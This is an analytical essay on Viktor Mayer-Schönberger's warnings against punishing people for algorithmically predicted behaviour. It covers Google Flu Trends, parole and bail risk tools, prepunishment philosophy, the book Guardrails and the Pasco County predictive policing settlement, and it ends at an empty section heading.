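# Viktor Mayer-Schönberger on predictive algorithms and punishment for propensity

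## The book and the predictions it was worried about

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger is an Austrian legal scholar who studies how societies govern information. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile, *Professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger*, lists him as professor of internet governance and regulation and one of the institute's three statutory professors. According to Keble College's *Viktor Mayer-Schönberger*, he came to Oxford in 2010 after working as a software entrepreneur and spending a decade on the faculty of Harvard's Kennedy School. His book *Delete* (2009) argued that digital information about people should expire, an idea later adopted in European "right to be forgotten" laws.

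In 2013 Mayer-Schönberger published *Big Data* with Kenneth Cukier, then data editor of *The Economist*. They are enthusiastic about most of what they describe, but they warn that institutions may start to punish people for things an algorithm predicts they will do. Mayer-Schönberger repeated this warning in talks and interviews over the next two years. Espinal (2013), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, quotes their phrase for this, "penalties based on propensity". A propensity is a person's estimated likelihood of acting in a certain way, calculated from data about that person and others. Punishment for propensity means holding a person responsible for, or penalising them over, an act that is only predicted. A shop would be doing this if it calculated that a teenager was likely to steal and banned the teenager for that reason, before any theft.

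### What the authors meant by big data

Big data is the analysis of very large or near-complete data sets to find patterns that small samples would not show. Completeness matters more than size. In a 2014 lecture recorded by the University of Oxford, Mayer-Schönberger said that 60,000 data points can be enough if they cover almost all of what is being studied.

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Rise of Big Data*, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger use an election poll to explain the advantage of complete data. A random sample of several hundred voters works well for forecasting how a whole state will vote, but it may contain only a couple of single, university-educated Asian American women under 30, and a pollster can learn almost nothing about that group from so few people. Records for everyone solve this problem and also let analysts ask questions that nobody had in mind when the data were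 collected. Mayer-Schönberger gave an example on The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a Washington radio programme, in March 2013. There had been rumours of match-fixing in Japanese sumo for years, but a sample of bouts turned up nothing. When researchers analysed every match over ten years, they found the fixing where nobody had expected it.

Data on that scale are rarely clean, and the authors think this often matters less than people trained to work with small samples expect. Their example is machine translation. In the 1990s IBM fed a computer the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in careful English and French versions, and had it infer which words in one language best matched words in the other. The results were promising, but then progress stalled. Google later used billions of pages of much rougher material, including corporate websites and scanned books, and produced better translations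 in 65 languages.

They consider the most important change to be a move from looking for causes towards accepting correlations. A correlation is a statistical tendency for two things to occur together, which does not show that one causes the other. In the University of Oxford lecture, Mayer-Schönberger said Walmart analysts had found that customers stock up on strawberry Pop-Tarts before a hurricane, as well as on batteries and torches. Nobody knew why, but the company moved the Pop-Tarts to the front of the shop and sold more of them.

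When MacKinnon (2013), in *We urgently need to safeguard free will*, asked Mayer-Schönberger whether big data meant the end of scientific theory, he called the idea "preposterous". He also accepted that some correlations are accidents, as some must be when analysts test millions of candidates. But in *Tackling Global Problems with Big Data* (2013), the transcript of a session that he and Cukier held at Chatham House in London, he went on to say that our beliefs about causes are far more prone to error than big-data correlations. He offered no measurement to support that comparison, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one in general.

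The economic side of the argument is that organisations can now reuse data for purposes nobody planned, whereas they used to collect data for one purpose and then discard them. Inrix, a Seattle company, collects the location and speed of some 100 million drivers to warn them about traffic jams. It found that weekend traffic around shopping centres tracks the shops' revenue, and it teamed up with a hedge fund that trades on the pattern before the shops report their earnings.

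The work of Carolyn McGregor, a computer scientist who studied premature babies at a Toronto hospital, combines all of these ideas. Such babies catch infections easily, and by the time symptoms show it can be too late for treatment to work. In *Diktatur der Daten* ("Dictatorship of Data"), a speech in German, Mayer-Schönberger (2014) describes how she took more than 1,200 readings of the babies' vital signs every second, of varying quality, and searched them for patterns that tend to come before an infection. She could then predict infections 24 hours before the first symptoms, and nobody had to explain the pattern to act on it. The pattern was a surprise, he told his Oxford audience, because the vital signs became steadier, which the doctors he had asked took as a reason to send a patient home.

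In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger are more cautious about the same research. They say that the Canadian team is still developing the method and that doctors will "eventually" be able to act earlier. By 2014 Mayer-Schönberger was presenting the method as a working success, without saying how often it gave false alarms.

### Google Flu Trends

Another of the authors' favourite examples, Google Flu Trends, had gone wrong a few months before the book came out. To build it, Google's engineers took the 50 million most common American search terms from 2003 to 2008 and compared their use with flu records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. They kept the 45 terms that together matched the records best. CDC figures arrive a week or two late, but the system could use searches to estimate the spread of flu almost in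 real time.

Google Flu Trends' estimate of the national flu peak at Christmas 2012 was almost double the CDC's, as Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* reported the following February. Google later published its own analysis, which found that the system had overshot by more than six percentage points, nearly six times its worst previous overall error, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*.

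The authors explained the failure differently at different times. In the essay they pointed out that search habits keep changing and that news coverage affects them. At their London session, Cukier suggested that the CDC might have been wrong instead, because workers who feared for their jobs in a recession would stay away from clinics; he himself called this answer "flippant". In the 2014 University of Oxford lecture, Mayer-Schönberger said that Google had built its model in 2009 and never updated it. Once the engineers added data from 2010 and 2011, he said, the forecast for December 2012 came out "almost spot on".

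That explanation holds up fairly well but leaves things out. The trouble began before December 2012. MedCity News, relaying an analysis in *Science*, reported that Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and that a projection from three-week-old CDC figures would have done much better. According to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), the errors were also autocorrelated, meaning that one week's error resembled the last, and they varied with the season. Regular updating can catch such errors, which supports him. But Google had already revised its algorithms once, in 2009, after they badly underestimated flu at the start of the swine flu pandemic. *Nature* attributed that error to changes in how people searched during an exceptional event. This is awkward for Mayer-Schönberger, who used swine flu, on the radio and in Oxford, to show how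 useful Flu Trends was.

Google could discover its mistake because the CDC kept counting actual patients. Predictions about people can't always be checked this way. A parole board that keeps a prisoner inside because of a forecast never learns what he would have done if released.

### Three dangers

The authors' first worry is a loss of privacy. Data protection law mostly relies on telling people, when their data is collected, how an organisation will use it and asking for their consent. This approach fails when data is reused for new purposes. *Watched by the Web*, Premiere Speakers Bureau's repost of Michiko Kakutani's *New York Times* review, highlights the authors' point that nobody can give informed consent to uses that no one has yet imagined. Removing names does not help much either. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, Mayer-Schönberger recalled that the internet company AOL once released a large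 set of search terms to researchers after removing the users' identities. Within two days, reporters had identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

Mayer-Schönberger considers punishment for propensity a much less well-known danger, and at least as serious. It reaches well beyond the courts. The book's examples include forecasts that lead an employer to dismiss someone, a doctor to refuse a patient surgery and a social worker to visit a teenager judged likely to shoplift. He objects that such punishment denies people their free will.

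The authors also fear that people will trust data to show more than it does, which Mayer-Schönberger calls the dictatorship of data. He illustrated this in Oxford with an American analysis of used cars in which orange ones needed the fewest repairs. Listeners immediately think of reasons, such as orange cars being easier to see at night or their owners driving more carefully, but the analysis supports none of them. The essay also cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, who measured progress in Vietnam by the number of enemy dead. The counts were often inaccurate and were a poor measure of how the war was going.

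In Mayer-Schönberger's account, this habit of reading too much into data is what makes punishment for propensity tempting. A crime forecast rests on correlations, which cannot establish causes or responsibility, so treating it as evidence of guilt misuses it. Cukier added on the radio programme that a credit score rests on a few variables that people chose and can explain, but a future score might combine a thousand of them in a way that nobody can explain very well. That would strain due process, the fair procedure owed to a person before a decision against them, including notice, reasons and a chance to answer. A prisoner can dispute an error in his criminal record, but he would struggle to dispute the joint effect of a thousand variables.

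### What parole boards and police were using in 2013

The authors saw all this as close at hand. In Popular Science's *Should We Use Big Data To Punish Crimes Before They’re Committed?* (2013), an excerpt from the book, they write that parole boards in more than half of US states use predictions from data analysis as a factor in deciding whom to release. Mayer-Schönberger later put the number at 30 states. EEJournal's *Prisons turn to computer algorithms for deciding who to parole*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, gave a lower count, at least 15, for states that had begun to require some kind of risk assessment. A risk assessment is a score or category estimating how likely a person is to offend, default or cause some other stated outcome.

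The outcome that parole tools predict matters a good deal, and Mayer-Schönberger describes it differently in his two 2014 talks. In the German speech, he says the tools estimate how likely a prisoner is to be involved in a murder after release, while in the University of Oxford lecture he says they predict whether the prisoner will "be a criminal in the next 12 months".

The statistician and criminologist Richard Berk and his colleagues did build a tool to forecast murder, for Philadelphia's probation and parole department. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* summarises it. The tool estimated whether a person would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Everyone it assessed was already living in the community, and the department used the forecast to decide who should get closer supervision and more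 services. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes a Maryland version that forecast who among people on probation or parole was most likely to kill or be killed, which comes closest to the German speech's "involved in a murder". Maryland also used its forecasts to direct supervision and services. Mayer-Schönberger seems to have linked a tool of this kind to a decision it was not used for.

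The Philadelphia figures also show how a single accuracy figure can mislead. Mayer-Schönberger had told MacKinnon in their interview that predictions that are right 80% of the time are much better than a coin toss. The Philadelphia tool correctly classified 93% of the people who did not go on to a homicide charge and 43% of those who did. But only a little over 1% of the whole group faced such a charge, so a tool that cleared everybody would have been right almost 99% of the time. Suppose the department supervises 10,000 people and 100 of them will face a homicide charge. At the rates above, the tool would flag 43 of those 100 and about 690 of the other 9,900, so roughly sixteen of every seventeen people it flagged would not face a homicide charge. The department knowingly accepted many false alarms because it considered missing a killer worse than supervising some people unnecessarily. That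 reasoning might not hold if the flag kept people in prison.

The best-documented tool that did inform release decisions is the one used by Pennsylvania's state parole board. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, reports that his team finished developing it in the spring of 2013, just as the book appeared. For each prisoner, the board received one of three forecasts: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for some other crime, or no arrest. Each forecast came with a reliability rating of low, medium or high. The violent category ranged from murder to simple assault. Berk judged the forecasts by arrests over two years, and 58% of the people the board released after their first mandatory hearing were arrested again in that time.

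The Oxford version is more accurate than the German one, but its time span is wrong, or at least untypical, and it overstates what the tools predicted. They predicted arrests or, in the software that EEJournal mentions, a return to prison, rather than whether someone would be a criminal. Police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and many offences never lead to an arrest. The practice was also not new, since American parole boards have consulted risk assessments since the 1920s, as Berk notes. By 2013, the amount of data and the method of analysis had changed.

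The authors' descriptions of police forecasting also vary. In the Popular Science excerpt, they say that police in places such as Los Angeles and Richmond, Virginia, use it to choose "streets, groups, and individuals" for extra scrutiny. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, published within months of the book, they say the software forecasts where and when crimes may happen but does not, for the moment, single out individuals as suspects. Cukier gave both versions in Business Insider's *How Big Data Could Stop Criminals Before They Strike*. Asked whether the technology could identify criminals before they had committed a crime, he said yes, then described software that uses past crimes, weather and large events to decide where to send patrols.

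Predicting crime on a street corner casts suspicion on no particular person, so it differs greatly from predicting what an individual will do. The book's clearest example of a system aimed at individuals was still a research project. The US Department of Homeland Security had launched Future Attribute Screening Technology in 2007 to identify potential terrorists from their vital signs and body language, and it reported that the system was 70% accurate in tests. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier were unsure what that number meant, since the department might have told some test subjects to pretend to be terrorists.

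## Why he says people must be judged by what they have done

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier begin the passage printed in Popular Science with the opening scene of *Minority Report*, a 2002 film about a police unit that arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. An officer bursts into a house in Washington just as Howard Marks is about to stab his wife with scissors, and arrests him for her "future murder". Marks screams that he did not do anything. In the film, three clairvoyants supply the warnings. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier fear that data analysis could replace the clairvoyants, and they would object even if it predicted crimes well. They grant that such a system might make society safer or more efficient.

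### The argument

Mayer-Schönberger first argues that people can be held responsible only for what they have done. The law punishes bad acts rather than bad thoughts, and someone an algorithm predicts will steal may not even have thought of stealing yet.

Punishing a man for a theft he is only predicted to commit would abolish the presumption of innocence, the rule that the accused is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. A man accused of a past theft can produce a receipt or a witness who saw him elsewhere, but he has no such evidence against a prediction. In his German speech of May 2014, Mayer-Schönberger says that people punished on a prediction have no chance to prove their innocence. Prison makes this worse, because a prisoner can't disprove the prediction the way anyone else could, by having the chance to steal and not taking it.

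He adds that these people lose the chance to decide against the predicted behaviour when the moment comes, and this denial of free will is central to his objection. People do change their minds, sometimes at the last second. In the book, he and Cukier write that if we hold people responsible for acts they may never commit, we deny that humans can make moral choices.

Mayer-Schönberger also warns against using correlations to assign responsibility, which he called "abusing big data" in his lecture at the University of Oxford. Blaming someone for a theft means claiming that he caused it. If people who shop late at night had more arrests for theft, a shop might use this to decide when to employ a guard, but the correlation would not be grounds for blaming any particular late-night shopper.

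The authors also explain how a society that only wanted to prevent crime could end up punishing people in advance. If the police just stop a man before he acts, he may try again with impunity, whereas punishing him may deter him and others, so the authors call the wish to punish him "only logical".

That reasoning is flawed. The threat of punishment deters people because they can avoid the penalty by not committing the crime. If the penalty follows from a forecast, a man is punished whether or not he steals, and once punished he has less reason to hold back. The practice might frighten people into looking harmless to the algorithm, which is different from obeying the law. The warning still holds, though, because officials could find the reasoning persuasive despite its flaw.

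They expect better data to strengthen the temptation. Today's credit scores and insurance premiums profile people by treating them according to a group they belong to. Big data is supposed to pick out individuals instead and so end "guilt by association". They say this sounds acceptable if the aim is only to prevent unwanted acts, but becomes very dangerous once someone uses it to decide guilt. They probably accept the claim about individuals too readily, because a score built from a thousand variables still depends on what a group of other people with similar records did, even if that group is smaller and has no name.

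### How far he extends it

Besides the dismissed employee and the patient refused surgery, the book's examples from outside the courts include a spouse who files for divorce because of a forecast. In the German speech, Mayer-Schönberger adds that American car insurers give students with top marks a discount because such students cause fewer accidents, so a weaker student pays more even without having caused one. He also imagines an online shop that works out how much we want a product and raises the price, and a society that calculates which habits are bad for whom and pressures those people to change.

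These cases have less in common than he suggests. A surgeon who turns a patient away because the operation would probably kill him does not blame the patient, and the online shop does not accuse its customer of anything. If nobody is holding anyone responsible, the principle that responsibility requires an act does not apply, and a complaint needs other grounds, such as unfair pricing or a doctor's duty of care. Whether a dismissal assigns blame depends on the prediction behind it. An employer who fires a cashier because a model predicts she will steal is treating her as a thief, which would not be true if the reason were a predicted drop in customers.

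The hardest case in the book is a teenager who gets a visit from a social worker because a model predicts a high propensity to shoplift. The social worker may only want to help, and the boy remains free to steal or not. The authors answer that he will feel stigmatised in the eyes of others and in his own, so the visit may still look like a penalty. This is plausible, because nobody would think worse of him if the social worker visited every fourteen-year-old in town, but if he is the only one visited, the neighbours will infer that someone suspects him. The stigma then depends a good deal on how the visit happens and who hears about it, and a discreet offer of help might carry very little.

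In a German talk, *Freiheit und Vorhersage* ("Freedom and Prediction"), Mayer-Schönberger himself asked whether a social worker's visit, a refused driving licence or a doubled insurance premium counts as punishment. The refused licence fits his argument best, because someone barred from driving can never show that they would have driven safely.

Mayer-Schönberger made a much larger claim in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. He told MacKinnon that the core threat of PRISM was that someone would use its data to predict behaviour and punish people before they had acted, not that it invaded privacy. He called the danger "less '1984' than 'Minority Report'" (*1984* is George Orwell's novel about a state that watches everyone). He named no case of anyone using PRISM data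 this way. A reader objected beneath the interview that surveillance is itself harmful, because people who feel watched act differently.

His ranking of the two dangers also shifted. In the German speech he said that Orwellian surveillance may seem almost harmless next to punishment by prediction, but in his Oxford lecture a few months later he called surveillance half of the problem.

### The rule he wants

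In the Popular Science excerpt, the authors propose that government hold people responsible only for their past actions, not for statistical predictions of future ones, and that it not rely solely on big data when judging those past actions. They see this as extending justice, which already protects fair procedure, to give equal protection to human agency, a person's ability to choose their actions and bear responsibility for them. In May 2014, Mayer-Schönberger went further and called for the law to guarantee free will as a fundamental right.

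Mayer-Schönberger presumably means a duty on officials, which a court could enforce, to treat people as able to choose otherwise, since no constitution can make the will free if it is not.

The proposed rule leaves out much of what worries him because it binds only government, not private employers, insurers or spouses. The authors ask companies only to open their big data activities to scrutiny if these cause substantial harm to many people.

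Parole is also a difficult case, although it is one of their leading examples. A parole board can reply that the prisoner is serving a sentence for something he did, and that the forecast only affects how much of it he spends in prison. The ban on relying solely on big data would not constrain the board either, since the authors describe the forecast as one factor among several. To cover parole, the rule would have to forbid the state to keep anyone in prison longer because of a forecast, which is a stronger demand than the one they wrote.

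### Testing the argument

Mayer-Schönberger's argument depends mostly on the principle that responsibility requires an act, and less than he thinks on his point about correlations. If a proper experiment showed that losing a job drives some people to steal, a model built on that finding would rest on a cause, and he could no longer object that it mistakes correlation for causation. But a man who had just lost his job would still not have stolen anything. Ordinary trials also use statistical evidence, such as a DNA match, and few people object, because the evidence concerns an act that somebody committed. The warning about correlations helps to explain how people come to forget that responsibility requires an act.

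He also moves too quickly from prediction to the loss of free will. In Oxford he asked whether forecasts of everything people do would end free will. But anyone who knows an honest accountant well can predict that she will turn down a bribe, and nobody thinks this makes her choice less free. The prediction is good because it reflects what she cares about. Even an accurate forecast takes away someone's choice only when an institution acts on it, by closing off the choice or treating it as already made.

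His argument about error is stronger. He told MacKinnon that predictions of the future would become much better but never perfect. In the same interview he used a figure of 80%. If that is the chance that each person on a list will offend, and the state punishes ten people from the list, on average two of them would not have offended. This is a good reason not to punish them, but courts make mistakes too. If error were the only objection, it would no longer apply once forecasts were wrong no more often than juries. Since he expects forecasts to keep improving, he needs an objection that does not weaken as they improve.

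### If the prediction were perfect

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, called prepunishment, since Christopher New's 1992 paper "Time and Punishment". Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells the paper's main example. A driver called Algy is going to speed at 10:31 the next morning. He radios a policeman, Ben, and says he will pay the fine if Ben writes the ticket now, but will flee the country if Ben waits until after the offence. Ben writes the ticket, puts the next day's date on it, takes it to Algy's house and cashes the cheque that Algy's wife hands him. Algy speeds at 10:31 the next day.

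Ben does not seem to have done anything terrible by fining Algy before he speeds. New suggested that perhaps only "epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" keep us from punishing people in advance. In other words, we usually don't know enough about what people will do, and if we did, punishing them in advance might be all right. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), the fine looks acceptable because Ben knows beyond a reasonable doubt that Algy will speed. Criminal courts apply the same standard to past acts.

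The example is much milder than anything Mayer-Schönberger has in mind. Algy proposed the arrangement himself, and Ben could refund the fine if Algy kept to the limit after all, but no one can give back a year spent in prison. Ryan Lake asks whether it matters that Algy already intends to speed, and finds that New's reasons for fining him seem to hold just as well if he has not yet formed the intention. That version is much harder to accept, and it is closer to the case of the teenager, who may never have thought of stealing when the social worker rings the bell.

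Saul Smilansky argued against New in 1994 that respecting a person means leaving him the chance to do the right thing, an objection Lake describes as essentially Kantian. Mayer-Schönberger makes nearly the same objection when he complains that people lose the chance to choose otherwise.

Smilansky himself later argued that many philosophers cannot make this objection. In *Determinism and prepunishment*, Smilansky (2007) turned the example against compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if determinism is true and earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Beebee (2008) sets out the reasoning in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*. If determinism is true and we can predict everything, we can know that a certain person will commit a crime in a week. The compatibilist believes that this person will act freely and deserve punishment. We don't need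 to wait in case he changes his mind, because we know he won't. So the compatibilist has no strong principled objection to punishing him today, although by common sense it would be wrong.

Beebee thinks this argument fails for two reasons. Common sense is less clearly opposed to prepunishment than Smilansky supposes, since existing laws let prosecutors act on reasonable beliefs about what will happen if they do not intervene. And even if common sense were opposed, that would not show that determinism makes any moral difference. Lake similarly argues that prepunishment is just as much of a problem for philosophers who think free will requires determinism to be false.

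Other critics tried to explain how a compatibilist could object to prepunishment. Stephen Kearns, quoted in Smilansky's *Prepunishment for compatibilists* (2008), thought the practice so bizarre that just about anybody could resist it. *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism* offers a more specific answer. On a communicative theory, the state punishes people to convey blame for what they did. Someone who has not yet done anything has nothing to repent of, so the blame is out of place whether or not determinism is true.

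Mayer-Schönberger would do well to take this route. If the forecast were perfect, the lost chance to choose otherwise would count for little, since by assumption the person was never going to take it. The state would also never punish anyone who was going to stay out of trouble. His case would then rest on the claim he started from, that people can be blamed only for something they have done. Readers who accept that claim will reject even perfect prepunishment, unlike those who think, as New does, that the timing of punishment may not matter morally. This disagreement matters little for real forecasts, because New's argument requires near certainty and an 80% prediction falls far short of that.

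It is less clear what counts as having done something. In *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, Greene (2022) argues that supposedly imaginary cases of prepunishment, including those in the Philip K. Dick story behind *Minority Report*, are equivalent to some real cases in which courts punish people for attempted crimes. He concludes that if prepunishment is wrong, part of the criminal law needs to change, and that if it is not imaginary, its opponents cannot claim that common sense is on their side. In the film's opening scene, Howard Marks is about to drive the scissors into his wife, and an ordinary prosecutor could probably charge him with attempted murder, so he is a poor example of someone who has done nothing. The teenager, who has not even picked anything up, is a much better example.

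### *Guardrails*

Mayer-Schönberger returned to human agency in *Guardrails* (Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, 2024), written with Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich. They ask how society should shape the decisions people make. Their guardrails include food labels, laws against extortion, cooling-off periods for long-term commitments and the standard procedures pilots and emergency doctors follow. Like the rails along a road, and unlike a prison wall, these show people where the edge is but let anyone who really wants to climb over.

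This continues a theme from his earlier talks. He ended the University of Oxford lecture by asking for a space in which people can sometimes act against the data. In a June 2024 talk that Janus Boye summarised, he said that individuals should always have the opportunity to decide, even against the guidelines. His example was a chip that enforces the speed limit in a car, which he thinks takes too much away from the driver.

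In 2013 he and Cukier were fairly relaxed about prediction used just to prevent unwanted acts, and were alarmed only when it was used to punish people. He now also objects to prevention that leaves people no choice, so he opposes the speed chip even though it punishes nobody. He accepts an ordinary speed limit backed by fines, because drivers can choose to break it and are then punished for what they did.

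The story that opens *Guardrails* is a hard case for this view. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on course to collide near the German-Swiss border. The automatic warning systems told the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend, but an air traffic controller told the airliner to descend. The airliner's captain followed the controller, and everyone on both planes died. Pilots must now obey the warning system even if a controller contradicts it. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger deny that people should therefore do what machines tell them in general, and argue that the principles behind a guardrail matter more than whether it is technical or social. They may be right, but the collision shows that leaving people free to disobey a machine can lead to deaths, and someone who wanted to detain people based on forecasts could make the same point about crime.

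Mayer-Schönberger has also become more careful about free will. In the 2013 book, he and Cukier treated free will as a plain fact about humans, and argued that punishment for propensity would destroy it. He and Gasser later admit that we do not know whether we have agency, since biochemical processes may produce both our actions and our sense of choosing them. They embrace agency as something people experience. This position is easier to defend against a determinist, and it suits a legal right that governs how officials treat people without depending on a settled account of what the will is.

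His concern about agency also shifted. His earlier argument was about the person whom an institution judges, but in the talk that Boye summarised, he worried that the person making the decision may stop questioning the machine and become an automaton pressing a button. He mentioned a Korean airliner that crashed because, he said, its pilots had unlearned how to land by hand. Both concerns apply to a parole hearing. If a board member always follows the forecast, she no longer exercises her own judgement, and the prisoner has no one to persuade.

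Fuxreiter (2024), in *Book review*, draws from *Guardrails* the argument that AI works well only if we are content for things to stay as they have always been. The argument also applies to forecasts about people. A teenager's score is based on how similar teenagers behaved in the past, so it can't reflect his decision, just made, to behave differently. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reviewed the book for *Science* in *Governing society with flexible AI* (2024). In paragraphs that the journal cut for length, she calls human agency the core of the book and says it is "a very bad thing" that companies, and sometimes governments, increasingly write limits into inflexible software.

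The book is less definite about what the law should forbid. Kirkus Reviews warns that anyone who wants a one-size-fits-all model of regulation will be disappointed. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger instead offer the principles that guardrails should empower individuals, be rooted in society and encourage learning. When the leaders of three large AI companies seemed to agree in September 2026 that development should slow down, Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, recommended the book to readers who wondered what might be done. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he wrote an earlier book with Gasser. But the principles mainly concern helping people decide well, and they do not settle when a parole board may hold a forecast against a prisoner.

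## When a prediction may count against someone: other views and the evidence

Defenders of risk assessment would reply that a parole board has to forecast, because it can hardly decide whether to release a prisoner without some view of how he will behave. If it has no statistics, it will predict from its impression of him at the hearing, and he may find that prediction even harder to dispute.

Bail raises the same problem more sharply. Within a day or two of an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, based largely on whether the defendant seems likely to miss his court date or commit a crime. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court held that detaining dangerous defendants before trial is regulation, not punishment, so Mayer-Schönberger's proposed rule, which is about holding people responsible, might not cover it. But a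 jailed defendant can still lose his job, and since no court has convicted him, he has a better claim to be presumed innocent than a prisoner seeking parole.

### Judges and statistics

The best-known evidence that statistics forecast better than judges comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on the city's bail cases to estimate how likely each defendant was to miss a court date. They then compared the defendants the model would have jailed with those the judges did jail. The model used case information that the judges also had, but it did not use the defendant's race. The researchers had more than 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title.

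If the city had jailed the same number of people but chosen those with the highest estimated risk, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7% and other crimes by 11.1%. It could instead have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released about half of the top 1%, a group that missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general. When the researchers capped the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail at their share of all defendants, missed court dates would still have fallen by 23%.

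These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers knew what happened only to defendants whom the judges had released. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. That may be wrong, because a judge may have jailed someone over something that happened in court and wasn't in the file. As a check, they used the fact that some judges are far more lenient than others and that defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. The model's choices still prevented more crime than the stricter judge's did.

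Anyone who objects to jailing people over predictions should take the 42% figure seriously. Mayer-Schönberger's principle gives no reason to prefer a judge's hunch to a better forecast that keeps fewer people in jail. Getting rid of forecasts also doesn't guarantee that judges will treat each defendant as an individual. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recounts that Harris County, Texas, used to tie release in minor cases to a fixed payment schedule, and many poor defendants stayed in jail because they could not pay. Still, the city could equally use the model to keep its jail as full as before, and the statistics can't determine which it should do.

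The evidence on parole is similar. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* covers people released on parole in New York State between 2012 and 2015. It estimates that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate among those it released, while also removing racial disparities in release. The total number of arrests would still have risen because more people would have been out. The researchers also tested their model on prisoners whom the board had refused and who were released later, when their sentences expired. Researchers can therefore observe how refused prisoners behave after release, although someone released a few years later may not behave as he would have at the time.

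Tools that courts use have a poorer record. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York bail study, concede in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that many of these tools were less helpful than people had hoped and that some did harm. They blame shoddy construction rather than the idea of statistical prediction. COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, predicts whether a defendant will offend again. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, it was right 65% of the time in a well-known comparison, while untrained people recruited online were right 62% of the time after reading short descriptions of the same defendants.

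Ludwig and Mullainathan are just as critical of judges. They cite research in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it had been expected to win.

Courts usually give the forecast to a judge who can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether this improves on the algorithm alone in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges receive a recommendation to release or detain. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

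The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made good use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Human review can therefore improve on a forecast, but in this city it usually made the results worse.

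### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used what Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, calls a crude computer algorithm to identify "prolific offenders" who were likely to commit further crimes, although nothing required it to make such predictions. Many of those identified were under 18. Deputies then visited their homes repeatedly and looked for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets.

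Robert Jones, the father of one listed teenager, told FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times, once over the grass and once over the numbers on a house he was renting. Darlene Deegan's son, who was addicted to opioids, was also on the list. According to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program* (2024), deputies harassed her for three years, and she ran up $3,000 in fines for petty violations.

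The office had a separate "at risk" category for schoolchildren. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* lists some of the things that could put a pupil in it: a single D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or having been the victim of a personal crime.

This is the slide from prevention to punishment that Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier warned about. A deputy wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison", and another boasted in his annual review of helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses. It went beyond anything in the book in one respect, because Deegan paid fines over a forecast about her son when nobody had predicted that she would commit a crime. It also needed very little technology, and one of the residents' lawyers called the algorithm a "glorified Excel spreadsheet".

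Jones, Deegan and two other residents sued in March 2021. Early in the case, the court dismissed their claim that the programme denied them equal protection, partly because people whom police expect to offend are not a group that the constitution specially protects, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. Mediation failed in 2022. The sheriff settled for $105,000 in December 2024, just before trial, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. He also promised never to revive the programme, and the court kept the power to enforce the settlement.

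Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented the residents, but the sheriff's admissions are in the settlement itself. The sheriff accepted that the visits went beyond the ordinary freedom to knock on someone's door, interfered with family relationships and violated due process. These admissions cover only the deputies' conduct during the visits. The settlement leaves open whether police may keep a list of likely offenders, and no court decided that question because there was no trial. If deputies had watched the same families discreetly from the street, they might not have violated any of the rights the sheriff admitted violating.

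### What accuracy can settle

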